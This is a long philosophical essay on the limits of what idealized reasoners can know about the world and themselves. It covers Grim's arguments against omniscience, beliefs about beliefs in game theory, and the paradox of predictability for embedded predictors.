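# Limits on what an ideal reasoner can know about the world and about itself

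## What would it mean for a reasoner to know everything?

An idealized agent is a mathematical model of a reasoner that leaves out some of the limits of real reasoners. The agent holds beliefs, revises them as evidence comes in and picks the actions that best serve its goals, and it never forgets, tires or makes arithmetic mistakes. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use such models to say what good reasoning is before they ask how close a person or machine can come to it. In many of the models, the agent also knows things that no person does, such as every theorem of mathematics or everything about its own mind. Logicians and philosophers have argued that some of this knowledge is impossible for any reasoner, however large or fast. Their arguments concern different kinds of knowledge, though, and "knowing everything" can mean at least five things.

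The example of a chess player in the middle of a tournament game is enough to tell them apart. She knows the rules perfectly. It is her opponent's turn, and on her next turn she must choose between a quiet move and a sacrifice that opens a sharp attack.

### Five ideals

Omniscience is the most demanding standard for a reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the usual definition, on which an omniscient agent knows every true proposition. Some philosophers add that it believes no false one. This changes little, since an agent that knows a truth and plainly sees that another claim contradicts it can hardly believe that claim too. An omniscient player would know the best move, what her opponent had for breakfast and, if there are truths about the future, who will win the tournament.

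Logical omniscience is knowledge of every logical consequence of what one knows, including every theorem. In chess, the rules and the position on the board settle whether a sacrifice wins against every defence, because the game has finitely many positions and no dice or hidden cards. A logically omniscient player who knew the rules and the position would therefore know the answer. An actual player knows both but not the answer, and neither does anyone else, at least with most of the pieces still on the board. Chess had still not been completely solved when Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reported Musk's view that it will be.

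An agent with complete knowledge of its own present mind is never wrong about which mental state it is in and is aware of all its mental states. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) is evidence against the idea that people meet either condition. Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, but he is mistaken. She is now wrong about one of her attitudes and unaware of another, her actual trust in her mother. Few if any philosophers today argue that people meet either condition for all mental states. The chess player might think that she is weighing the sacrifice on its merits when her decision is driven mostly by irritation with her opponent. Something close to this happened in experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. People said they preferred one product because of its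 quality, although the products were identical and the preference apparently came from the products' positions. Wilson later conceded that the results concern the unconscious sources of a decision and leave open how well people know their current conscious states.

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own future outputs, choices or successes, and an ideal self-predictor would foresee its every act. A reasoner can have either self-prediction or knowledge of its present mind without the other. The player may know exactly how strongly she leans toward the sacrifice now and still not know which piece she will touch in ten minutes, because she still has ten minutes of thinking to do. She may also know, from watching herself do it in fifty games, that she will offer a draw when her clock runs low, yet have no idea why she does it.

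The truth may also not be among the possibilities she considers. A learner's prior is its degrees of belief before it sees any evidence. The prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true world some positive probability, a condition also called realizability. Our player wonders whether her opponent studied this opening at home or is improvising. If he is actually receiving moves from a computer through an earpiece, and this has never occurred to her, then none of her hypotheses about him is true.

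An omniscient agent would also meet the other four ideals, provided that there are truths about what it will do, but the reverse does not hold. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes a video-game player called Alexei who can hold any game entirely in his head. He knows how each game would respond to every button press and is unsure only which game he is playing, so he is logically omniscient but ignorant of plain facts. Conversely, an agent could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, and so have the true world among its hypotheses, but work out only roughly what follows from them, as the chess player does with the board.

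### Credence, evidence and choice

Most of the models describe belief using credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two norms that most theorists in this tradition accept. First, an agent's credences over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, should sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the agent should set its credence in each possibility the evidence excludes to 0 and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

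Say the player starts with a credence of 0.5 that her opponent has prepared this opening. She thinks a prepared opponent would reply at once with probability 0.8, and an improvising one with probability 0.2. Her credences in the four combinations are then as follows.

| | Replies at once | Thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Improvising | 0.10 | 0.40 |

He replies at once. She sets the right-hand column to zero, which leaves 0.40 and 0.10, and divides each by their sum, 0.50. Her credence that he is prepared is now 0.80. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line, with H for the hypothesis that he is prepared and E for the evidence of the quick reply:

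P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8

To choose a move she also needs utilities, numbers that measure how much she values each outcome. Let a win count 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The expected utility of a move is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by her credences. Suppose she expects the sacrifice to bring 0.9 on average against an improviser and 0.3 against a prepared opponent, and the quiet move to bring 0.5 against either. Before the reply, the sacrifice had an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, so she would have preferred it. After the reply, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so she should play the quiet move.

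One popular defence of the first norm uses bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. If credences set the prices the agent will accept, it will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The link between credence and price is open to dispute, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a bet she is confident of winning.

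This calculation involves three of the ideals. Given the rules and the position, the claim that the sacrifice wins against every defence is true in every possibility or false in every one, so the norms require a credence of 1 or 0 in it. The player might say 0.6, which seems sensible with half an hour on her clock but violates the norms. Anyone who obeys the norms exactly is logically omniscient.

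The earpiece example shows why a grain of truth matters. Scaling up a credence multiplies it by some factor, so a credence of zero stays at zero. If the player starts with zero credence in the earpiece, each quick, strong reply will instead bring her closer to certainty that her opponent prepared at home, which is false, even though she follows the rule correctly.

Self-prediction causes a different problem. To compare two moves by conditional probability, the player needs credences about what happens given each move, and calculating these requires dividing by her credence that she will make that move. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if she is already certain she will play the quiet move, the calculation for the sacrifice comes to 0/0.

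### Limits of size and limits of place

The player is a bounded agent because she would run out of time and memory before she could work out the best move. An unbounded agent is an idealized agent with no limit on either, so an unbounded chess player could follow every continuation to the end.

Whether an agent is part of the world it reasons about is a separate matter. An external agent is outside that world and affects it only through fixed channels, as Alexei affects his game only through the controller. Demski and Garrabrant contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent, who is part of the world she reasons about. Which action she takes is therefore a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head. She is also made of the same materials as everything else in it, so she can alter herself or run into a copy of herself. The best-known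 idealized reasoners are external. Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that computes the whole future from the present state of every particle. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an unbounded agent that learns over all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

People are both bounded and embedded, so the two distinctions are easy to confuse. An ordinary chess program is bounded, because it has only a few minutes and a few gigabytes of memory. But as far as its own calculations go it is external, because the game it analyses contains pieces and squares and no computer. A human player with unlimited time and memory would be unbounded but still embedded. She could work out every line of play, but if her opponent watched her face and adjusted his moves to what he saw, her own thinking would be part of what she had to predict. More computing power removes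 ignorance of consequences, but it is far from obvious that it helps a reasoner predict a situation that depends on her own thinking.

### The diagonal argument

Several proofs that some kind of knowledge is impossible follow the pattern of the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than the set of whole numbers. The argument takes a supposedly complete list and builds an item that differs from every entry on it. A small table illustrates the method using three programs, each of which answers three questions with 1 for yes or 0 for no.

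| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0. Flipping each one gives 1, 0, 1. This row of answers differs from Program 1's on question 1, from Program 2's on question 2 and from Program 3's on question 3, so none of the three programs gives it.

With three digits there are eight possible rows, so a list of three must leave some out. The method also works for longer lists, even infinite ones, as long as every row has its own column. If someone claims to list all the programs of a certain kind, but a program of that kind could look up each diagonal answer and return the opposite, then the list is incomplete.

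One can resist a diagonal argument by denying that the flipped row is an item of the right kind, or by denying that the items form a list. One can also allow answers between 0 and 1. Flipping turns an answer x into 1 − x, which leaves ½ unchanged, so a program that answers ½ on the diagonal agrees with its flipped counterpart there. A value that a function leaves unchanged, as flipping does ½, is called a fixed point. Much of the dispute over particular diagonal arguments is about whether one of these responses is available.

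### Where idealized agents appear

Ideal reasoners appear most obviously in decision theory, the study of rational choice, because maximizing expected utility requires an agent to have the relevant credences and be able to do the calculations. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, assumes at least as much. In its standard models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an agent knows a proposition when it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. The entry gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard but hears a hen clucking in it, and cannot tell whether there is also a silent dog. She knows about the hen but not about the dog. On the strictest version of the model, she also knows that she knows about the hen and that she does not know about the dog. She knows all the theorems too, because a theorem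 is true in every world.

Economists long modeled people as having full information and unlimited computing power. Gobet (2016), in *From Bounded Rationality to Expertise*, recalls that Herbert Simon, who made the limits of human reasoning a field of study, called this a "fantasy". Simon objected that the environment is too complex for anyone to know fully, and that human attention is scarce and human learning slow. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that this ideal in particular raises a broader and deeper problem than the one epistemologists and logicians usually discuss.

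Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, use idealized agents to ask what a very capable system would do, however it is built. The choice of model matters in practice because a worrying or reassuring conclusion about such a system may depend on assuming that the agent stands outside the world or knows every theorem. If it does, we would like to know whether the conclusion still holds without that assumption.

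Defenders of idealization often reply that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it, or that theorists can remove the unrealistic assumptions one at a time, as physicists do when they add friction to a frictionless model. Both replies are reasonable when the ideal is merely distant, but they are harder to apply when it contradicts itself, because it is then unclear what coming closer to it would mean. The questions to settle are therefore which of the five ideals are impossible, for which kinds of agent, and whether reasoning with an impossible ideal leads to mistakes.

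## Is the idea of knowing all truths consistent?

The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued since the 1980s that no reasoner could be omniscient. He had the God of classical theology in mind, but his arguments use nothing specific to God, so if they work, they rule out any knower of all truths. In *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim calls them "as close to a knock-down argument as one ever gets". His main critics accept that he found a real paradox but deny that omniscience is its source.

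### The Cantorian argument

Grim's best-known argument rests on Cantor's theorem, which holds that every set has more subsets than members. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, illustrates the theorem with three pencils on a desk, which have eight subsets: three of one pencil, three of two, one of all three, and the empty set.

For infinite sets, we need the diagonal method to show that no pairing of members with subsets includes every subset. Suppose we could pair every member of a set with one of its subsets and leave no subset out. Let D be the set of members that do not belong to their own partner. Since D is a subset, it must be the partner of some member d. If d belongs to D, then d belongs to its partner, so it should not be in D. If d does not belong to D, then d does not belong to its partner, so it should be in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the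 pairing must have missed a subset.

Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, applied the theorem to truths:

1. Suppose that some set T contains every truth.
2. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
3. Pick any truth, say that snow is white. For each subset of T, it is either true that this truth belongs to the subset or true that it does not. Each subset therefore supplies a truth of its own.
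4. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of T, and more truths than members of T. T has left some out, which contradicts step 1.

Grim extends this argument to omniscience by adding that everything an omniscient being knew would form a set of all truths. Since there is no such set, he concludes that there is no such being. He compares knowledge to the whole numbers. Just as every number has a larger one, every body of knowledge leaves out some truth that a larger body would include.

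### Does knowing every truth require a set of truths?

*Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) is a correspondence about this last step. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, was willing to grant that no set contains all truths, but he saw no reason why an omniscient being should need one, since being omniscient only means knowing each truth. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true without first gathering all propositions into a set. Mathematicians likewise prove that every set can be well-ordered, although standard set theory has no set of all sets.

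Grim answered by restating the argument without sets. Take the truths that some being knows, and consider the properties that apply to at least one of them, along with one property that applies to nothing. Suppose that each known truth has one of these properties as its partner. Then consider the property of being a known truth to which its own partner does not apply. No known truth can have this property as its partner, for the same reason that no member could have D, so there are more such properties than known truths. But for each property there is a separate truth, such as the truth that it is a property, so there are more truths than the being knows. Grim defines "more" through relations between individual things, and he later gave a version worded entirely in the plural, with references to "these truths" but never to a collection of them.

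Plantinga responded by denying that the diagonal property exists. This denial is easy to accept if every property is its own partner. The argument then requires the property of not applying to itself, which Russell's paradox had already made suspect because it applies to itself exactly if it does not. Grim replied that even if "being a known truth to which its partner does not apply" fails to pick out a property, it is still a condition or a description. There is a truth about each condition too, so the argument can be repeated with conditions in place of properties. Grim also asked for a general rule for telling good diagonal properties from bad ones. Plantinga had none, and proposed to go case by case and give up whichever premise had the least intuitive support.

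Plantinga's other objection is that the argument refutes itself. Its general conclusion, that no proposition is about all propositions, is itself about all propositions. At least one of its premises must also generalize over all propositions, so if the argument were sound, that premise would not exist. Grim admired this reply and retreated to particular cases, claiming that for any being that supposedly knows everything, he could find a truth it misses. Plantinga thought the retreat failed, since even the particular version refers to pairing things with all propositions. Lembke adds that the same reasoning works just as well against the claim that all existing things exist, which nobody wants to give up. In *The Being That Knew Too Much*, Grim (2000) admits to the "gravest second thoughts" about this part of his work, though he doubts that they rescue omniscience.

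The Cantorian argument can fairly be called a paradox rather than a disproof. Its assumptions cannot all be true, whether or not anyone can state its conclusion. But Plantinga is right that the same difficulty arises for any claim about all propositions, including the law that no proposition is both true and false, so giving up omniscience while keeping the laws of logic does not avoid it.

### Other places to look for the error

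Perhaps there are some things about which nothing is true. Grim reports that the philosopher Keith Simmons argued for something like this in 1990, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a later, more technical reply by Simmons that uses levels of sets. Some alternative set theories also block Cantor's theorem, by not allowing certain conditions to define a set. Grim objects that the things meeting such a condition still exist. If we apply the same restriction to truths, we must say that nothing is true about certain definite things, not even that they exist. Lembke argues more modestly that some of these alternative theories have a set of everything, so the lack of one in the standard theory does not show that such a totality is impossible.

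*Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility* (Luna Cabañero, 2012) traces the argument to Platonism about mathematics, roughly the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone constructs them. The alternative is to treat truths as indefinitely extensible, which means that any definite collection of them can be used to specify a further truth. There is then no complete collection whose subsets we could compare with its members. Grim could accept much of this view, since his 1988 paper ends by suggesting that the universe is open and incomplete. The disagreement is about whether anything in such a universe could count as omniscient.

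*Truth without truths* (Catterson 2023) questions whether there are separate truths to count. A cup of water divides into two half cups, each of which is also water, and the concept of water doesn't determine how many waters there are. Catterson argues that propositions are like pictures in this way. Every part of a perfectly detailed picture of a llama is itself a picture, accurate or inaccurate, of part of the llama. On this view, an omniscient being would grasp a single accurate picture of the whole world, and there would be no answer to how many truths it knew. This stops the argument from Cantor's theorem, because the theorem compares numbers of definite items. But we ordinarily take "snow is white" and "grass is green" to be two truths, and it is hard to imagine a picture that shows only that one or the other holds. Catterson replies that an abstract representation can resemble the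 logical form of an "or" statement without looking like anything.

### A truth that one agent cannot believe

Grim's Divine Liar needs no counting. Take any candidate for omniscience, call her Ada, and consider this sentence:

*Ada does not believe that this sentence is true.*

If the sentence is true, Ada does not believe it and so does not know it. If it is false, she believes that it is true, and so believes a falsehood. Either way, she is not omniscient. Her brother, however, can conclude that the sentence is true if he notices that she does not believe it.

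If the sentence is meaningless, then it is not true, so Ada, who believes only truths, does not believe that it is true. But that is exactly what the sentence states, so we seem to have shown that it is true after all.

The standard treatment of such sentences, which goes back to Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski, arranges truth in levels. A sentence that calls others true may refer only to sentences on lower levels, so no sentence can refer to its own truth. This blocks the Divine Liar and would also block the Cantorian argument. It blocks the paradox of the Knower too, from which Grim argues that an agent with a certain kind of knowledge about its own knowledge would contradict arithmetic. Grim replies that anyone who uses the hierarchy against these arguments concedes his point. If no notion of truth covers every level, there is no such thing as knowing the truths of every level. If there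 is such a notion, we can use it to write a new Divine Liar.

I think this is Grim's better argument.

The argument needs only a language that can describe both an agent's beliefs and the truth of the language's own sentences, not any premise about sets or the number of truths. It shows only that for each agent there is a truth that agent cannot know, and nothing prevents other agents from knowing it.

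### What only the shopper knows

Grim takes his third argument from a story by the philosopher John Perry. Grim imagines following a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket aisle, looking for the person who is making a mess, and then realizing that the torn sack is in his own cart. He learns "I am making a mess". This differs from "Patrick Grim is making a mess", which he could know even with amnesia, and from "he is making a mess", which he could think about a man in a mirror without recognizing himself. Only the first-person thought explains why he stops and tidies up. Grim concludes that nobody else can know what he knows in thinking it, so no being knows everything that is known.

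Perry thinks the shopper knows the same thing before and after, but is in a different state of belief. Grim finds this incredible, because the shopper has plainly learned something. Yujin Nagasawa suggested that a being is omniscient if it knows everything that a being of its kind could know. Grim points out that a stone would then be omniscient, since there is nothing a stone could know.

Edward Wierenga's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is more promising. It treats "I am making a mess" as true at some perspectives and false at others, where a perspective is a person at a time. An omniscient being must know what is true at every perspective, and must also know in the first person whatever is true at its own. It would know that "I am making a mess" is true for the shopper at noon. It would not think "I am making a mess" itself, but it would not be missing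 any knowledge, because the thought is false at its own perspective. Grim would say this changes the definition of omniscience, but the change seems reasonable.

The example still matters for an embedded agent. He could read a complete description of the supermarket, including every shopper and sack, without learning which shopper he is. This question does not arise for an external agent, because he is not one of the shoppers.

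### Models that fix the possibilities in advance

Most formal models of knowledge begin with a set of states, each a way things might be, complete in every respect the model covers. An event is a set of states, and a proposition is the event containing the states in which it is true. *A neglected response to the Grim result* (Beall 2000) shows that Grim's count fails on this view of propositions. Whether a given truth belongs to a given set is a necessary matter, so the truths in Grim's third step all hold in every state. They are therefore the same proposition, and Grim's argument does not produce a different truth for each subset.

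Grim also gives a version with contingent truths, which joins "snow is white" to each claim about membership. Beall replies that adding a necessary truth to "snow is white" doesn't change the worlds in which it holds, so the result is just "snow is white" again.

A small model shows the same thing for another contingent version, given by Catterson, which assigns to each set of truths the further truth that all its members are true. Let the three states be rain, snow and dry weather. They form eight events, and if it is raining, four of these are true: rain, rain or snow, rain or dry, and the event that contains all three states. The four truths have 16 subsets, but the statement that every member of a subset is true is always one of the same four events, because the intersection of events containing rain also contains rain. In this model there is a set of all truths, with four members, and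 an agent that knows it is raining knows them all.

So omniscience is consistent in such models, but an agent that knows one necessary truth knows them all, because there is only one. Beall acknowledges that many philosophers reject the view for reasons like this. Drawing finer distinctions between propositions brings the paradox back, and it then threatens more than omniscience. In *Grim Variations*, Lampert and Waldrop extend Grim's arguments to more modest accounts of what God knows, and trace the problem to the idea of a perfectly logical reasoner. The Cantorian case suggests why. If a reasoner's beliefs form a set and it misses no mathematical truth, it will have a separate belief about each subset of its beliefs, and therefore more beliefs than it has, which is a contradiction.

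### Beliefs about beliefs

The weather model leaves the agent's beliefs out of the states. Suppose each state must also specify which events the agent believes. With three states there are 8 events, and an agent might believe any selection of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of beliefs. Each state can specify only one set, so three states cover at most three of the 256, and the shortfall grows as states are added.

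| States | Events | Possible sets of believed events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |

Many of the 256 possible sets of beliefs are unreasonable, such as those that include both that it is raining and that it is dry. If the agent's beliefs must be consistent and include all their consequences, its strongest belief determines the rest. That belief can be any of the seven non-empty events, so there are seven possible sets of beliefs, which is still more than the three possible states of the world.

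A model of a single agent usually doesn't need most of these beliefs. Game theorists have more reason to want them all, because a player who reasons about an opponent should be able to consider any belief the opponent might hold. Say that Ann *assumes* something about Bob if it is her strongest belief about him. If Bob has three possible states, Ann needs at least seven, one for each non-empty set of his states she might assume. Bob then needs at least 127 to do the same for Ann's seven, and Ann then needs more than 10³⁸.

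It would be more realistic to ask only for the assumptions that players can put into words. An infinite model can have as many states as there are sentences, so counting no longer rules this out. But in 2006 the game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler proved that it is still impossible. Ann is *doubtful* if she believes that Bob's assumption about her is wrong. If Ann assumes that Bob assumes that she is doubtful, is she doubtful?

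Suppose Ann assumes that Bob assumes that she is doubtful, meaning that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she is doubtful, then the assumption she attributes to Bob is correct, yet she believes it is wrong. If she is not doubtful, then that assumption is wrong, so she believes it is wrong, which makes her doubtful. No model can therefore contain a state in which Ann makes this assumption about Bob. The Brandenburger-Keisler theorem shows more generally that, apart from trivial cases, every model lacks some assumption that the players could state in first-order logic, the basic logic of "all", "some" and "not", using only facts about who considers what possible. The difficulty arises because each player's beliefs are part of what the other reasons about, much as the predictors in David Wolpert's theorems are part of the world they predict.

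This seems to contradict an earlier result. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, a model that contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. A player's type gives their credences about the weather, about the other player's credences about the weather, and so on without end. Under fairly mild conditions, every probability distribution over the weather and the other player's types is the belief of some type.

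The construction works because it restricts what counts as a belief. A type assigns probabilities only to events that can be built from simple ones, such as intervals, in countably many steps. By Cantor's theorem, the set of points between 0 and 1 has more subsets than points. But the probabilities of the intervals with rational endpoints determine a whole probability distribution. These probabilities form a countable list of numbers, and there are only as many such lists as there are points. The space can therefore contain a type for every distribution, though not for every subset.

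The puzzle about Ann also fails to arise, because it requires a strongest belief, which may not exist. Someone who is certain that a randomly chosen point lies between 0 and 1 is equally certain that it is also not exactly ½, or exactly ⅓, and no belief in this series is the strongest. One can instead use the smallest closed set with probability 1, where a closed set is one that includes its own boundary. But the states in which Ann is doubtful need not form a closed set, so the model need not contain a Bob who assumes that she is in one of them. This matters little for most games, but it means that "every possible belief" in a universal type space refers only to beliefs of a certain mathematical form.

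### Can an agent know that it is missing something?

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, uses a model with a fixed set of states to argue that an agent that is not omniscient cannot know that it is not. In the model, Ω is the event that contains every state, KE is the event that the agent knows E, and ¬ means "not". Rathke makes two assumptions. The first, Truth, is that the agent knows only what is true, which means that KE lies within E. The second, Monotonicity, is that if E lies within F, then KE lies within KF, so an agent that knows something also knows whatever follows from it.

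The theorem is that K¬KΩ is empty, meaning that there is no state in which the agent knows that it fails to know Ω. By Truth, K¬KΩ lies within ¬KΩ. Like every event, ¬KΩ lies within Ω, so by Monotonicity K¬KΩ also lies within KΩ. No state is in both KΩ and ¬KΩ, so K¬KΩ is empty.

The proof is correct, but ¬KΩ is a much stranger condition than ordinary ignorance. Ω is true whatever happens, and by Monotonicity an agent that knows anything knows Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. Rathke has therefore proved that nobody can know that they currently know nothing, which is unsurprising, since knowing it would be knowing something. In a two-stage version, Rathke shows that an agent that has since learned something can know that it previously knew nothing.

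An agent can, however, know about its ordinary ignorance. Suppose the agent in the weather model can tell when it is raining but cannot tell snow from dry weather. This satisfies both assumptions. When it snows, the agent does not know that it is snowing. But it knows that it is not raining, and that in either remaining state there is a truth it does not know. So it knows that it is missing something, much as Zoe knows that she cannot tell whether there is a silent dog in her yard.

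Rathke also claims that the agent cannot know whether it knows everything. Rathke argues that K¬KΩ is empty whether the agent fails to know Ω in some state or knows it in every state, so the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. This does not follow, because the agent may also know that it *does* know Ω. Consider an agent that knows each event exactly when the event is true, so that KE = E for every E. This satisfies Truth, since E lies within E, and also Monotonicity. Then KΩ = Ω and KKΩ = Ω, so the agent knows every truth in the model, and in every state it knows that it does. The claim is therefore false under Rathke's own assumptions.

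An agent like this could still wonder whether its three kinds of weather are the only kinds. But the model has no state for a fourth kind, such as hail, so no event in the model represents this doubt, and no theorem about K can settle it.

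## Can a predictor inside the world predict everything in it?

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an all-predicting demon in 1814. The demon illustrates determinism, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every later time. If determinism is true, it seems that a demon with enough information and computing power could predict everything.

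Whether the demon can predict everything depends a lot on whether it is outside the world or inside it, because a demon inside the world must also predict its own calculations and announcements.

### The lamp that lights the other colour

A box has a red lamp and a green lamp, and a button of each colour. At 11:59 the demon must press the button that matches the lamp it expects to see lit at noon. At noon the box lights the other lamp. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a box of this kind and notes that anyone could build the circuit. The demon may know exactly how the wiring works and all the laws of physics, and it may calculate for as long as it likes before 11:59, but its prediction will be wrong whichever button it presses. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

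Takács also sets out an analysis that the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers published in 2010. On their account, the paradox arises when an embedded predictor meets two further conditions. The revelation condition is that the prediction reaches the system it is about. The contrapredictivity condition is that this system then does the opposite. Let P be the prediction and A the outcome, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The prediction is correct if P = A, but the wiring ensures that A = not-P. Putting these together gives

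P = not-P

which is false for 0 and false for 1. If the demon writes its prediction on a slip of paper and hides it, the box has nothing to react to and the difficulty disappears. It also disappears if someone rewires the box to light the lamp that matches the button, since every prediction is then correct.

An external demon can correctly predict which light the original box will show. Suppose the embedded demon presses red whenever it cannot find a correct answer. In a deterministic universe, the external demon can work out that the embedded demon will press red (P = 0) and that the box will then light green (A = 1), so it correctly predicts green. Its prediction, P\*, is separate from P and has no effect on the wiring, so the external demon can set P\* equal to A whatever P is.

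The embedded demon could do the same calculation and realize that green will light at noon. But it cannot report this by pressing the green button, because then red would light. So far, the paradox limits what a predictor can correctly announce but leaves open what it can know.

### Can a chooser outrun a secret prediction?

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) accepted that people can falsify forecasts they hear about, but thought this was no great threat to psychology, since a psychologist can keep her forecasts to herself. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He tried to show something stronger, that some human behavior can't be predicted even in secret.

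Scriven therefore imagined a person who isn't told the prediction but wants above all to do something unpredicted. She knows what information the predictor has and can calculate anything that follows from it before she chooses. If the information implied that she would order tea, she would work this out and order coffee. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain a falsehood or imply nothing about what she will order. He compared this to Gödel's theorem, since more knowledge about her would allow new predictions but always leave some that nobody could make.

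In a deterministic universe, the conclusion is false if the predictor's information is complete, because a true and complete description of yesterday, together with the laws of nature, implies what she will order today. The mistake is to assume that she can always calculate in time everything that follows from her information. Her order is one of those things, and it depends on the result of her calculation.

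In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson made explicit an assumption in Scriven's argument, which they call the Compatibility Premise. It says that there is some amount of calculation for the predictor and some amount for the avoider that would let both finish. But the predictor has to work out what the avoider's calculation will do, and the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's calculation, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson find no reason to believe the premise.

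If a predictor and an avoider must each trace every step the other can take and then add a few of their own, they cannot both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. If the avoider has a million steps and the predictor has two million, the predictor can finish, but the avoider cannot duplicate the predictor's steps and so never finds out what to avoid. If the avoider has three million steps instead, the predictor cannot finish. For any avoider there could be a predictor who succeeds, and for any predictor there could be an avoider who escapes, but it does not follow that some avoider could escape every predictor.

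Scriven might instead give the avoider unlimited time, so that she can delay her choice until she has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Each would wait for the other, and neither would ever stop unless the Compatibility Premise is true.

The lamp box only has to detect which button the demon pressed. It does not need to duplicate any calculation, so there is no such race. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that extra time and computing power do not help a predictor that must feed its answer into the device.

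### What an embedded demon cannot find out

Ismael's own explanation begins with the demon's information. Determinism guarantees that the *total* state of the universe fixes what happens next, but not that any list of particular events does. However long a list of events before noon may be, Newton's laws allow one universe in which they all happen and the green lamp lights, and another in which they all happen but something not on the list prevents it from lighting. The demon would have to know that its list was complete, and it can never establish that by collecting more items.

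Special relativity gives a concrete example, because nothing travels faster than light. Radiation that leaves the Sun at 11:51:30 reaches the Earth at about 11:59:50. It can disturb the lamp at noon, but a demon on Earth cannot take it into account at 11:59. Determinism can therefore be true even though no embedded demon ever has enough information to be certain of the future. Chaotic systems add a separate, practical limit, because small measurement errors grow rapidly in them.

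This is a good reason to doubt that an embedded Laplacean demon could exist, but it does not explain what goes wrong with the lamp box. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst notes that it would be easy to build a device that tolerates small uncertainties, such as one that lights green whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with modest knowledge could foresee what such a device would do if left alone. Dorst also asks about a demon that guesses the total state and calculates from there. The demon's ignorance explains why it might guess wrong, but does not explain why it would have to guess wrong.

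Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. On a Humean view, the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens. They therefore depend partly on what the box does at noon, so a demon facing such a box may be unable to know them beforehand. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the situation is logically impossible and that nothing further needs explaining. Dorst agrees that it is impossible but still wants to know why, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains why a theorem is true to one that only shows that it is.

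The second half of Ismael's account gives a simpler explanation, which is that every route from the past to the lamp passes through the button. To calculate which lamp will light, the demon must first calculate which button it will press, and if it then changes its mind to match the result, the result changes too. Ismael also gives a version without delay or wiring, in which someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa.

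### Is determinism to blame?

In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on determinism. He imagines a tiny universe made up of a row of five dominoes, a heavy block and two slots for the block near the last domino. The first domino falls and knocks over the next, and so on. The block keeps the last domino standing if it is in the nearer slot, but lets it fall if it is in the farther one.

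The demon must now indicate its prediction with the block, using the near slot for "the last domino will fall" and the far slot for "the last domino will stand". Every prediction fails, which looks mysterious if the demon knows all the laws of this universe. Syrakos then rewrites the instruction without mentioning predictions: put the block in the near slot and have the last domino fall, or put it in the far slot and have the last domino stand. The laws rule out both, so the instruction is impossible to follow, but this doesn't show that dominoes are unpredictable.

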